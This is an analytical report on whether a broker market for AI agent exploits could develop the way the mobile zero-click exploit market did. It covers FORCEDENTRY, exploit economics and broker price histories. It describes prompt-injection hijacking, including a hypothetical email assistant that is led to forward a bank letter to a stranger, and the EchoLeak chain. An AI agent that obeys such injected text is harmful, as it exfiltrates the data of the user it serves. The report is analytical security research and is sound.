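# Will a market for AI agent exploits develop as the mobile zero-click market did?

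## What an agent exploit is, and what it would mean for a market to form

An exploit is a working method that turns a flaw in a computer system into control of that system or access to its data. Governments and their contractors buy exploits for mobile phones. The most expensive kind, the zero-click exploit, takes over a phone without any action by its owner. Brokers advertise payments of several million dollars for one. The buyers hide their purchases from Apple and Google because a flaw soon stops being useful once the maker knows about it.

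AI agents are a newer target than phones. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and act for a user, and a hostile message it reads during its ordinary work can make it act against that user. Security researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, but it is much less clear whether anyone will buy, hoard and resell them as brokers and governments do with attacks on phones.

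### How a zero-click attack on a phone works

One of the best-documented zero-click exploits is FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones by the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured a copy in 2021 after somebody used it against a Saudi activist, and Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero team, analyzed it. In 2016 NSO's customers were still using one-click exploits, which they sent as links in text messages and which failed if the target did not tap the link. FORCEDENTRY needed only the target's phone number or Apple username.

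The attack began with a file whose name ended in .gif, a format used for short looping animations. Apple's iMessage app processed such files before displaying the message, to make the animation loop forever. The code for this step ignored the file name and guessed the format from the contents, and NSO's file was really a PDF. Anyone who could send a message could therefore reach the phone's PDF reader and, inside it, a decoder for JBIG2, a 1990s compression format for scanned documents. The decoder counted the symbols in a file with a 32-bit number, and a crafted file could push the total past the largest value that number could hold, making it wrap around to a small one. The program then reserved too little memory and wrote the excess data over whatever was next to it.

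On its own, the flaw would only have crashed the program. NSO's engineers arranged the phone's memory so that the overflow corrupted the recorded size of the page the decoder was drawing, which let drawing commands read and change memory far outside the page. They used more than 70,000 of these commands to build a small working computer out of logical operations on single bits, and ran the start of the next stage on it. The next stage was necessary because the decoder ran in a sandbox, a process that the operating system walls off from the rest of the phone, and escaping it required another exploit.

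An exploit chain is a set of exploits combined to reach the attacker's goal. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) examines a later NSO chain, which Citizen Lab tied to one flaw in Apple's image code and another in its Wallet app. The chain worked on the newest version of the iPhone's software at the time.

The JBIG2 flaw was a zero-day until Apple learned of it. Apple released a fix on 13 September 2021, and from then on the flaw was an n-day, usable only against phones whose owners had not installed the update. N-days keep some value. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* reports that sellers on criminal forums went on offering exploits for months or even years after a patch, though buyers would typically pay $2,000 for an n-day exploit and over $10,000 for a zero-day.

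Zero-click attacks on phones continue. NSO's Pegasus spyware infected the iPhone of a member of the Serbian student movement through iMessage in December 2025 and January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026). Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) is the first public confirmation that a spyware company delivered a zero-click attack through targeted advertisements. Smalley's *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (2026) reports that the company, Candiru, allegedly hired an advertising firm to place the ads, and that the campaign infected the devices of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists.

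### How a message can take over an agent

Suppose a lawyer, Marta, has an assistant that summarises her unread mail every morning. The assistant consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools, permissions and memory. The harness fetches twenty new messages and pastes them below the developer's instructions in the prompt, the one long text given to the model. If the model's output contains a request to search the mailbox or send a message, the harness carries it out.

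One of the twenty messages comes from a stranger and looks like a query about an invoice. Further down, the stranger asks whoever is handling the mailbox to find the latest letter from the bank and forward it to an outside address for verification. The model then outputs a search request and a send request. The harness runs both because Marta allowed the assistant to search and send. She reads the summary but never opens the stranger's message.

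This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. No memory overflowed, and the harness worked as its programmers intended. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the way language models work. In SQL injection, a much older attack, somebody types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to favour their own instructions, marking outside material as data or filtering suspicious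 messages, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls attacks like the one on Marta agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines the term as a type of prompt injection. A wider definition is more useful for a question about markets, so here an agent hijack is any attack that makes someone else's agent act for the attacker, whether the weakness is in the model, the harness or both.

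### Three attacks that share a name

Security firms already describe attacks on agents in the terms used for phone exploits. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that the firm Zenity presented "zero-click and one-click exploit chains" at the Black Hat conference against ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and other products. Despite the shared terms, what there is to sell differs, because people use "agent exploit" to mean an ordinary flaw in the harness, a prompt injection, or a chain that joins the two.

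The harness of Marta's assistant could have an ordinary software flaw. For example, the code that opens attachments might pass the file name to the operating system unchecked, so that a file with the right name runs a command. An attacker who knows this doesn't need to influence the model. The flaw behaves the same way every time, and changing a few lines of code removes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that software bugs of this kind get an entry in the public CVE catalogue, a patch and an agreed timetable for disclosure, while prompt injections sit in a grey zone. An exploit broker could test, buy and resell a harness exploit under the contracts it uses for phone exploits. But where the harness runs on the provider's computers, a fix reaches every user at once and leaves no n-day.

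A prompt injection is harder to trade than a mobile zero-click exploit, partly because it works only some of the time. OpenAI (2026) set up a bug bounty, a reward for privately reported flaws, for issues that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts a hijack of a victim's agent only if the attack succeeds in at least half of all attempts. A prompt injection is also just text, which anyone can reword. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases because attackers can rephrase them endlessly, and a seller can likewise offer one idea to several buyers in different words.

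Supply is not obviously scarce either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some families of attack worked on more than one model, and those that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. If buyers would pay a high price for any of these attacks, it would probably be for those that work on the most robust models.

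The chain is the type of agent exploit that most resembles FORCEDENTRY. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes one against Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined an injected email with ordinary gaps in the product's link filtering. The maker can permanently close the software gaps in such a chain, while the attacker can rewrite the injection, so a buyer would mostly be paying for knowledge of the gaps.

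Attackers can exploit some agents without chaining vulnerabilities together. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* uses the name "return-to-tool" for injections that make an agent use its own authorised tools against the person it serves. A phone attacker has to defeat several layers of security, whereas Marta had already given her assistant every permission the thief needed.

### Who sells, who brokers and who buys

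Phone exploits are sold by independent researchers, small firms and sometimes defence contractors' employees, who have no right to sell them. Brokers connect these sellers with buyers. Crowdfense, one of the best-known brokers, tests and improves the exploits it buys before offering them to selected institutional customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days*. In a 2018 statement, Crowdfense said it was interested only in exploits that government agencies can lawfully use to extract information from specific targets.

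Not every broker claims to be so selective. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian company that had publicly offered rewards for exploits of American software. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the company had acquired at least eight cyber tools built for the exclusive use of the US government and select allies. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) reports that it resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. A former employee of the contractor Trenchant had earlier pleaded guilty to selling at least eight of that company's exploits to a Russian broker.

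Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that most confusion about prices comes from mixing up four different products: the bare flaw, the single exploit that does one useful thing, the full chain, and access to a victim. Product makers buy flaws to repair them. Single exploits are bought by people who assemble chains, or by criminals who already have some access to a system. In May 2026, for example, ZeroFox reported a forum advertisement, at $160,000, for an exploit that only raises an intruder's privileges on a Windows server. Governments and spyware companies buy chains, often with maintenance included. Carahsoft, which resells technology to public agencies, lists a package that combines at least 50 reports a year on exclusive zero-days with either three lower-level exploits or one full chain. The package includes a guarantee that at least four capabilities will keep working throughout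 the year.

Access is a different product from an exploit. Criminal groups known as initial access brokers, which Claremont Graduate University (2025) describes as specialists in infiltration, break into systems and then sell the access. Their customers do not much care how the brokers got in. A buyer of Marta's mailbox would be as happy with her stolen password as with a hijack of her assistant. An active trade in the contents of people's AI accounts would therefore be poor evidence that anyone trades in agent exploits.

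### Five features of the mobile market

The trade in phone exploits has five distinguishing features, and we can look for a counterpart to each in agent exploits. These could appear at different times, and a market for harness flaws could develop all five even if one for prompt injections developed none.

Brokers of phone exploits publish standing offers to buy them. SC Media reported that Crowdfense's 2024 offers ran up to $9 million, and Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* still compiled price lists from several programmes in early 2026. But anyone can advertise a price. IRIS C2, a Virginia company, offered as much as $7 million for exploits, and Krebs on Security (2026) found that it was run by two convicted felons with a history of fake intelligence firms, apparently without any direct government contract. The equivalent for agents would be a public price,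 open for months, that someone other than the maker offers for a working hijack of a named product, along with some sign that the buyer has paid. A bug bounty doesn't qualify because the maker pays it to fix the flaw. The injection tools that criminals advertise from about $150 a month, according to Tarre (2026) in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, don't qualify either, because those are offers to sell.

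Buyers also pay for exclusivity, meaning the seller tells nobody else, including the maker. Crowdfense asks for "exclusive capabilities", and Krebs on Security notes that many US contractors pay for sole rights. Exclusivity is valuable because each additional user of an exploit raises the chance that a victim detects it. For agent exploits, evidence of exclusivity would be a contract that forbids resale and reporting, or a price list that offers more for sole rights. The contract would have to cover the technique, not just one product. Otherwise the seller could resell an attack that works across models for use against another company's agent.

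Stockpiling means keeping working exploits unreported for later use. A researcher who stays silent until the maker has shipped a fix is not stockpiling. Stockpiling is worthwhile only if the exploits last. Ellis cites 2017 data from the RAND research institute, in which such an exploit lasts around 6.9 years and has a 5.7% chance each year of someone else finding the same flaw. He suspects that exploits now last less long. Evidence of a stockpile of agent hijacks would be a leaked inventory, or logs of an attack working on victims long before anyone reported it. The holder would also have to test each attack against every new version of the model.

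A market would also include resale to governments as a service. Beer and Groß call NSO a provider of "access-as-a-service", meaning that it sells a packaged product to states that lack their own hackers. The equivalent for agents would be a console where a police officer enters a suspect's email address and receives whatever the suspect's assistant can reach. The vendor would replace the attack whenever it stopped working. Phone spyware that copies chatbot conversations from an infected handset would not qualify, because the attack exploits the phone and not the agent.

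Finally, prices rise as products become harder to attack. When the broker Zerodium raised its offers in 2019, Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* relayed the explanation that demand was growing and targets were becoming harder to break. These two causes are hard to separate. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price for zero-day WhatsApp* attributes higher prices for WhatsApp exploits to better phone security, but also mentions Russia's war in Ukraine. Showing the same pattern for agents would require prices from different dates for the same effect on the same product, and a separate measurement showing that attacks on it had become less successful in between. Prices might also stay flat even as agents became harder to attack. Ellis argues that buyers judge an exploit against the cheapest substitute, and for a mailbox that may well be a stolen password.

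## The economics of holding an exploit instead of reporting it

A person who finds a serious flaw can report it to the product's maker, or keep it secret and use or sell an exploit for it. A report earns at most one payment, and the maker's fix then makes the exploit useless. A secret exploit provides access until it stops working, and its owner cannot know when that will be. It can be valued like a machine that earns money every year but may break down permanently on any day.

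### The value of a working exploit

Suppose an intelligence agency owns one exploit. The yearly benefit is the most the agency would pay for a year of the access the exploit gives. Yearly maintenance is the cost of keeping the exploit working as the product changes. The yearly chance of loss is the chance that the exploit fails for good because the maker fixes the flaw, rewrites the code around it for some other reason, or catches somebody using the exploit. The discount rate is the return the agency could get by spending the money elsewhere.

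At the highest price worth paying, the exploit has to do as well as that alternative. Over a year the agency receives the benefit minus maintenance, and it expects to lose the price multiplied by the chance of loss. What remains must equal the price multiplied by the discount rate. Rearranging gives:

price = (yearly benefit − yearly maintenance) / (yearly chance of loss + discount rate)

The formula assumes that the chance of loss never changes, so a five-year-old exploit is as likely to fail next month as a new one. The average life in years is then one divided by the yearly rate of loss. This rate is the expected number of losses per year, not a probability, so it can be greater than one for short-lived exploits. If exploits last six weeks on average, an owner who replaced each one the moment it failed would lose an average of 8.7 a year.

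Suppose an exploit brings its holder $2 million a year and needs no maintenance, and the discount rate is 10%. An average life of 6.9 years, the figure from a study of real exploits, means a loss rate of 14.5% a year. The exploit is then worth $2 million divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.245, or about $8.2 million. With an average life of six weeks, chosen only for illustration, the divisor rises to 8.77 and the value falls to about $0.23 million.

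| Average life | Losses per year | Highest price worth paying | Left after three months from a stock of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.145 | $8.2 million | 8.7 |
| 1 year | 1 | $1.8 million | 7.0 |
| 6 weeks | 8.7 | $0.23 million | 1.0 |

Keeping a six-week exploit available all year takes about nine replacements. Buying all nine in January would make little sense for the agency, because unused exploits expire too, and it would probably have one left by April. It would do better to pay a supplier up to about $2 million a year for uninterrupted access and let the supplier find the replacements. A stockpile is even less attractive if one change by the maker, such as a new version of an AI model, can break several exploits at once.

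The formula gives a ceiling, and the actual price may be far lower. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that price depends on scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the buyer's other options, as well as production cost.

### How long exploits stay secret

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, calculated the 6.9-year average for RAND. They used records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which came from an anonymous group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for nation-states, and nation-states used many of its products. Analysts looked up when BUSBY had found each flaw, then searched vulnerability databases and mailing lists for any outsider who had since described it. They counted an exploit as dead from the day an outsider made the flaw public.

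Only 127 exploits had a recorded start date and a clear status. Many were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart could not simply average their lifetimes. They fitted a model with a constant chance of loss, as the formula assumes, and estimated a mean lifetime of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8. By a separate estimate that does not need this assumption, a quarter of exploits are lost within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 and three quarters within 9.5. A constant rate would give 2.0, 4.8 and 9.6 years, so the assumption fits quite well, except that young exploits are lost somewhat faster.

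The 6.9-year estimate measures how long a flaw stays secret, and an exploit can stop working well before the secret is out. The estimate leaves out 21 exploits that no longer worked on current versions because the maker had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw. Yet the exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that code changes broke most of their exploits. In most cases, the analysts also lacked permission to test an exploit on the product's latest version. These exploits probably worked for less than 6.9 years.

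The nine exploits that BUSBY had bought did worse than those it had developed itself. Two stopped working after the maker rewrote the code, and the other seven lasted an average of 1.4 years. The sample is tiny, but bought exploits are what a market trades, and a life of 1.4 years would cut the price in the example from $8.2 million to about $2.5 million.

A market may not need exploits that last seven years. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy with exploits that lasted 12 months. The team preferred that code changes break its exploits after about 18 months, so that it could sell new ones.

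Ablon and Bogart also measured collisions, in which a second party independently discovers the same flaw. They divided the 14 years into one-year periods and removed dead exploits from the stock after each period. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. The figure was 0.87% with 90-day periods and 40% with a single 14-year period, so a collision rate is hard to interpret without its time span.

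The chance of loss in the formula should be about 14.5% a year, the rate implied by a 6.9-year life. The 5.76% figure is a median across years for a stock that includes exploits of uncertain status. Using it would wrongly raise the price in the example to $12.7 million.

### The dispute over rediscovery

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found collisions to be much more common. It examined more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. The paper counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only two of the 57 OpenSSL flaws were rediscovered.

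These figures are corrected from an original estimate of 15% to 20%, which The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Soon afterwards, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged that they had mistakenly counted some Chrome duplicates that came from Google's own automated testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The revision lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points but left them well above RAND's.

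Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the samples contain different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's developers chose flaws for secret operations. People who report flaws to software makers often use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, and two people running similar fuzzers tend to find the same flaws. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues support this explanation. Of its most severe flaws, 16.9% had a second discoverer, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

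The two teams also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often vulnerabilities in one secret collection became publicly known, while Herr and colleagues measured how often a second report reached the maker between the first report and the public fix. Herr and colleagues probably missed some rediscoveries because this window is short, but other researchers may also be looking at the same code during that time. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports came within a month of the first.

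Neither team measured how often two parties secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, noting that critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find the same flaw and also keep it secret, which leaves no public record.

RAND's rate is probably the better guide to an exploit that specialists built for a government. The higher rates suit flaws that many people look for with similar tools, such as a prompt injection that hundreds of contestants could find in one public competition.

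The dispute over rediscovery rates affects the decision to disclose more than the price. Even if the agency in the example lost exploits at Android's 21.9% a year, it could pay about $6.3 million for one. But a government may also have to count the harm to its own citizens if an adversary finds the same flaw. US agencies weigh this in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether to tell a maker about a flaw. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.76%, the expected harm cancels a $2 million benefit if one rediscovery would cause about $35 million in damage. At 21.9%, about $9 million in damage is enough.

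### When to use an exploit and when to wait

The formula treats the chance of losing the exploit as fixed, but the owner can change it, because every use risks exposing the exploit. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) therefore uses two probabilities. Persistence is the probability that an exploit will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it now, and stealth is the same probability if the owner does.

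In their model the owner knows how much is at stake this year but not what future years will bring. The owner picks a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. Let p be the chance that they do, G the average gain when they do, and w the present value of a dollar received next year. With persistence P and stealth S, the value V of the exploit is:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first term covers years in which the owner uses the exploit, and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives:

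V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which the roll of a six-sided die sets each year's stakes and w is 0.9. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, always using the exploit is worth 5.47 to its owner. Waiting for a 3 or higher raises that value to 5.77, while waiting for a 6 lowers it to 2.94 because the exploit usually expires first. If persistence is only 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, the best policy is to use the exploit at once, whatever the stakes.

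It therefore makes sense to wait before using an exploit when it would stay usable in the meantime, when using it is likely to expose it, and when a few rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. Governments often face such events. Criminals who steal card numbers gain about the same on any day, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that these criminals should use an exploit as soon as they can and for as long as they can. If agent exploits expire quickly, people might buy and use them without stockpiling them.

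Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases are weaker support than the mathematics. They explain the timing of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, by its reliance on four zero-day exploits, which probably gave it low persistence, but they estimated that persistence after the event. They also apply the model to China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. China acted earlier than the model recommends, and they conclude that it would have done better to wait. The model is more useful for advising an exploit's owner than for predicting what owners do. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that some of the model's quantities are hard to measure, and they propose a model with fewer of them.

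Axelrod and Iliev also predict that a thriving exploit market will partly undermine itself. Higher rewards attract more people to the search, and they find more of the flaws that others are holding. Persistence falls, so owners use their exploits sooner, and prices drop because supply has grown and each exploit stays usable for less time.

AI is now adding to the search for vulnerabilities. Axelrod and Iliev cite a count of just over 400 serious problems in Firefox in the three years from 2009 to 2012. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 alone, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found 271 of the bugs fixed in one Firefox release. The two counts may not use the same definition of a serious bug, but the recent pace is much faster. Ellis describes a collision in which Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in the SQLite database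 software that somebody was apparently already preparing to exploit. The RAND and Harvard samples both predate such tools and may understate today's collision rates.

### Maintenance and cheaper substitutes

The worked example assumed no maintenance, which is unrealistic for a well-defended product. After every update, engineers must check whether the exploit still works and repair it if it does not. Ellis estimates that on the hardest targets, maintenance costs exceed the combined cost of discovery and development within 12 to 18 months. His example is a chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year. An agency that gained $2 million a year from that chain would lose money even if it got the chain for free. At half that maintenance cost, the highest price worth paying would be about $3.3 million.

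For a prompt injection, maintenance might mean testing the text against each new model and rewording it when it fails. Maintenance could be cheap if a language model does the rewording, or impossible if the new model resists the whole technique. In the formula, rewording is a running cost and a failed technique is a loss.

Buyers also have other ways to get access. If stolen passwords would give the agency the same access for $300,000 a year, the exploit saves it only that amount, and the most it would pay for the exploit falls from $8.2 million to $1.2 million. Such substitutes are common. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which attackers got in through stolen or misused credentials in 22% of cases and through software flaws in 20%. In investigations by the security firm Mandiant, exploits were the most common way in, at 33%, followed by stolen credentials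 at 16%. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, and a password is no substitute where the target uses strong authentication or would notice a strange login. An agent exploit would be worth most where it reaches something a password cannot, or attracts less attention.

### Selling a secret

An exploit can be valuable to its owner and still be hard to sell. Charlie Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, learned this after he found a flaw in common server software in 2005. *Now you can SELL security flaw* (Greenberg, 2007) reports that he offered it to a government agency five months later with no idea of its worth. He asked for $80,000 and the buyer agreed immediately, which suggests he could have asked for more. *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (Redmond Magazine, 2007) reports that an agency Miller would not name paid him $50,000.

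Miller's next attempt failed. In January 2007 a friend asked him to sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. According to The Register's *Zero-day sales not 'fair'* (2007), Miller thought a company might pay up to $20,000 and a government agency perhaps $50,000. He received only a handful of offers and haggled one company up to $12,000, but Microsoft released a fix before he could close the deal. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), Miller argues that unusual features of this trade make it particularly hard for researchers to earn a legitimate income from it.

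Showing an exploit to a buyer can give it away. Buyers want to see that it works before they pay, but a buyer who has seen enough can reproduce it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962. Experienced developers can find a software flaw from just a hint about which piece of code contains it, according to Ablon and Bogart. A prompt injection is even more exposed, because anyone who reads the text has the exploit.

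If the seller reveals nothing, the buyer faces what George Akerlof in 1970 called the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Suppose half the exploits on offer are worth $1 million each, half are worthless, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will pay at most $500,000. A seller who could get $600,000 worth of value from a good exploit some other way leaves the market. The share of worthless exploits then rises, buyers lower their offers, and more sellers with good exploits leave.

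Brokers of phone exploits reduce both problems through testing, staged payments and reputation. Ellis reports that, under terms disclosed in 2019 by Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, sellers received no advance. They got the first payment after the exploit had passed about 14 days of validation, and the rest over three to six months. Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit developer whom Ellis cites, said that his former company took on new customers only when existing ones recommended them. Schneier's *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* describes a trade that had matured substantially since Miller's attempts, with participants ranging from start-ups to large defence contractors. Sellers of agent exploits could use the same brokers instead of building this trust from nothing.

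These terms suit exploits that last for years. If exploits last six weeks on average, more than a quarter will expire during 14 days of validation, and most of the rest will expire before the last instalment. Validation is also harder because a prompt injection may work only some of the time. If one succeeds in seven of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. More trials would narrow the range, but each one may leave a copy of the attack in the provider's logs.

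A finder who dislikes these risks can still report the flaw. Miller noted that in 2007 the security company iDefense was offering $16,000 to $24,000 for flaws in important server programs. Reporting has recently become harder because bounty platforms have introduced deposits, limits on submissions and demands for working demonstrations to hold back a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that attackers face none of these requirements. In their model, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, and attackers reach more of the severe flaws first. These results are calculated from assumed values, and they do not show that researchers who give up on bounties start selling to brokers.

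### What a lasting market needs

Six conditions follow from this theory. The first is durability, meaning that an exploit has to last longer than it takes to test, sell and use it. If it lasts only slightly longer, buyers may subscribe to a supply of exploits, but they have little reason to stockpile them.

Reliability affects an exploit's value because a failed attempt brings no benefit and may alert the victim. If each failure also raises the chance of losing the exploit, one that works half the time is worth less than half as much as one that always works.

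Buyers pay extra for exclusivity when they can trust that nobody else has the exploit. *Vulnerability Bazaar* (McKinney, 2007) calls exclusive knowledge a key factor in a flaw's value, which is highest when very few people know about it. The buyer of a prompt injection might never find out that the seller had sold a reworded copy to someone else.

Exploits sell for more than they cost to produce because few people can produce them. Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimate the labour in a typical exploit at only about $30,000, based on a month to find the flaw and a median of 22 days to build the exploit, and excluding failed searches. Buyers whose own staff could produce an equivalent agent hijack in an afternoon would not need a broker. By the same estimate, a single developer needs more than seven weeks per exploit and could not keep up with exploits that expire every six weeks. A team might keep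 up, since BUSBY found between 10 and 29 exploitable flaws a year from 2004 to 2013, though these were spread over many products.

The market also needs verifiability, meaning that a buyer or a trusted broker can confirm what an exploit does without stealing it or making it less effective. It needs paying demand too, meaning buyers who can afford the exploit and for whom the result is worth more than the cost of the cheapest alternative.

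The values for agent exploits have to come from records of when an attack first worked, when it stopped working, how often it succeeded in between and what somebody paid for it. Theory cannot supply them, because the calculated price depends on how long an exploit is assumed to last. One wording of a prompt injection may last a few weeks, while a harness flaw that nobody else is looking for could last for years.

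## What price lists, leaked contracts and court records show about mobile exploits

Most published prices for phone exploits are offers by brokers who want researchers to contact them. Leaked emails, newspaper investigations and one criminal case are the sources for a smaller number of prices that buyers agreed to or paid.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects about 150 prices of both kinds. AI research agents compiled it, and it contains errors. For example, it dates the sentencing in the criminal case to October 2025, when the defendant had only pleaded guilty. But it cites a newspaper, leak or court file for most figures, so its prices for older sales, though second-hand, can be traced.

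### Advertised prices from 2012 to 2026

Forbes published the first price list in the mainstream press in March 2012, according to the compilation. Its journalist estimated the market rate at $100,000 to $250,000 for an exploit for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and $30,000 to $60,000 for one for Android. These estimates were for exploits that worked on a current version of the product, that only the buyer could use and that nobody reported to the maker.

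Zerodium, an American broker founded in July 2015, made offers in its own name. That September it temporarily offered $1 million for an attack on iOS 9 (Fortune, 2015). Its first full price chart, published that November, listed $500,000 for an iPhone exploit chain and $100,000 for an Android one. By January 2019 it was offering $2 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone.

In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. It would pay up to $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain with persistence, meaning the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) reports that the price of a similar iPhone chain had fallen to $2 million, a drop of $500,000. But in its own announcement, reproduced in *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive in the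 new Zerodium price* (Paganini, 2019), Zerodium mentioned a cut only for one-click iPhone exploits, so its offer for zero-click iPhone chains had probably not changed.

In 2019, the Dubai broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a full phone exploit chain. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* lists Crowdfense's 2024 maximums as $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, $5 million for a zero-click Android chain, and $9 million for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message.

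The highest offers came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker that the US later sanctioned. In September 2023 it advertised up to $20 million for full exploit chains against iPhones or Android phones. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* describes this as an increase from $200,000. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, treats the two figures as the ends of a price range, which seems more likely than a hundredfold increase. Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, said at the time that Zerodium and Crowdfense had not updated their public price lists and so probably paid more than the lists showed.

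| Date | Source of the price | iPhone, full chain | Android, full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Forbes estimate | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium offer | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense offer | up to $3 million | up to $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium offer | up to $2 million | up to $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero offer | up to $20 million | up to $20 million |
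| 2024 | Crowdfense offer | up to $7 million | up to $5 million |

The rows are not a consistent series because the companies differ, the Forbes figures may cover less than a full exploit chain, and only the later lists separate zero-click attacks from other attacks.

In August 2025, Advanced Security Solutions, a new company in the United Arab Emirates, also offered $20 million. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) reports that the offer was for exploits that could take over a smartphone through a text message. It only weakly confirms Operation Zero's price, because the new company's founder, Azizjon Mamashoyev, had previously worked with Operation Zero, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, blacklisted both companies in February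 2026.

Zerodium appears to have stopped trading. By May 2024 the trade press was reporting that it was absent from the market, and in January 2025 it replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key. It could still be buying privately, but it no longer makes public offers.

Crowdfense has the most recent offers that can be confirmed from an established broker. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* cites its price list, accessed on 4 April 2026, which offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain and $5 million for an Android one. The maximums were the same in 2024. IRIS C2, whose offers Krebs on Security examined in July 2026, is newer but has no known record of purchases.

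On Crowdfense's price list, only attacks on phones, Windows, Chrome and Safari reach $1 million. An exploit that runs an attacker's code in Word or Excel is worth up to $500,000, one for Outlook $300,000, and one for a Cisco or Fortinet firewall $100,000. Trend Micro considers the firewall exploits underpriced for the access they give, since attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims. A broker may therefore want exploits for a product without offering millions for them, and a future price for an AI agent exploit could be closer to Outlook's than to the iPhone's.

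### Why the million-dollar offers came when they did

Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, and the first Android phone followed in October 2008. Zerodium's million-dollar offer came eight years after the first iPhone.

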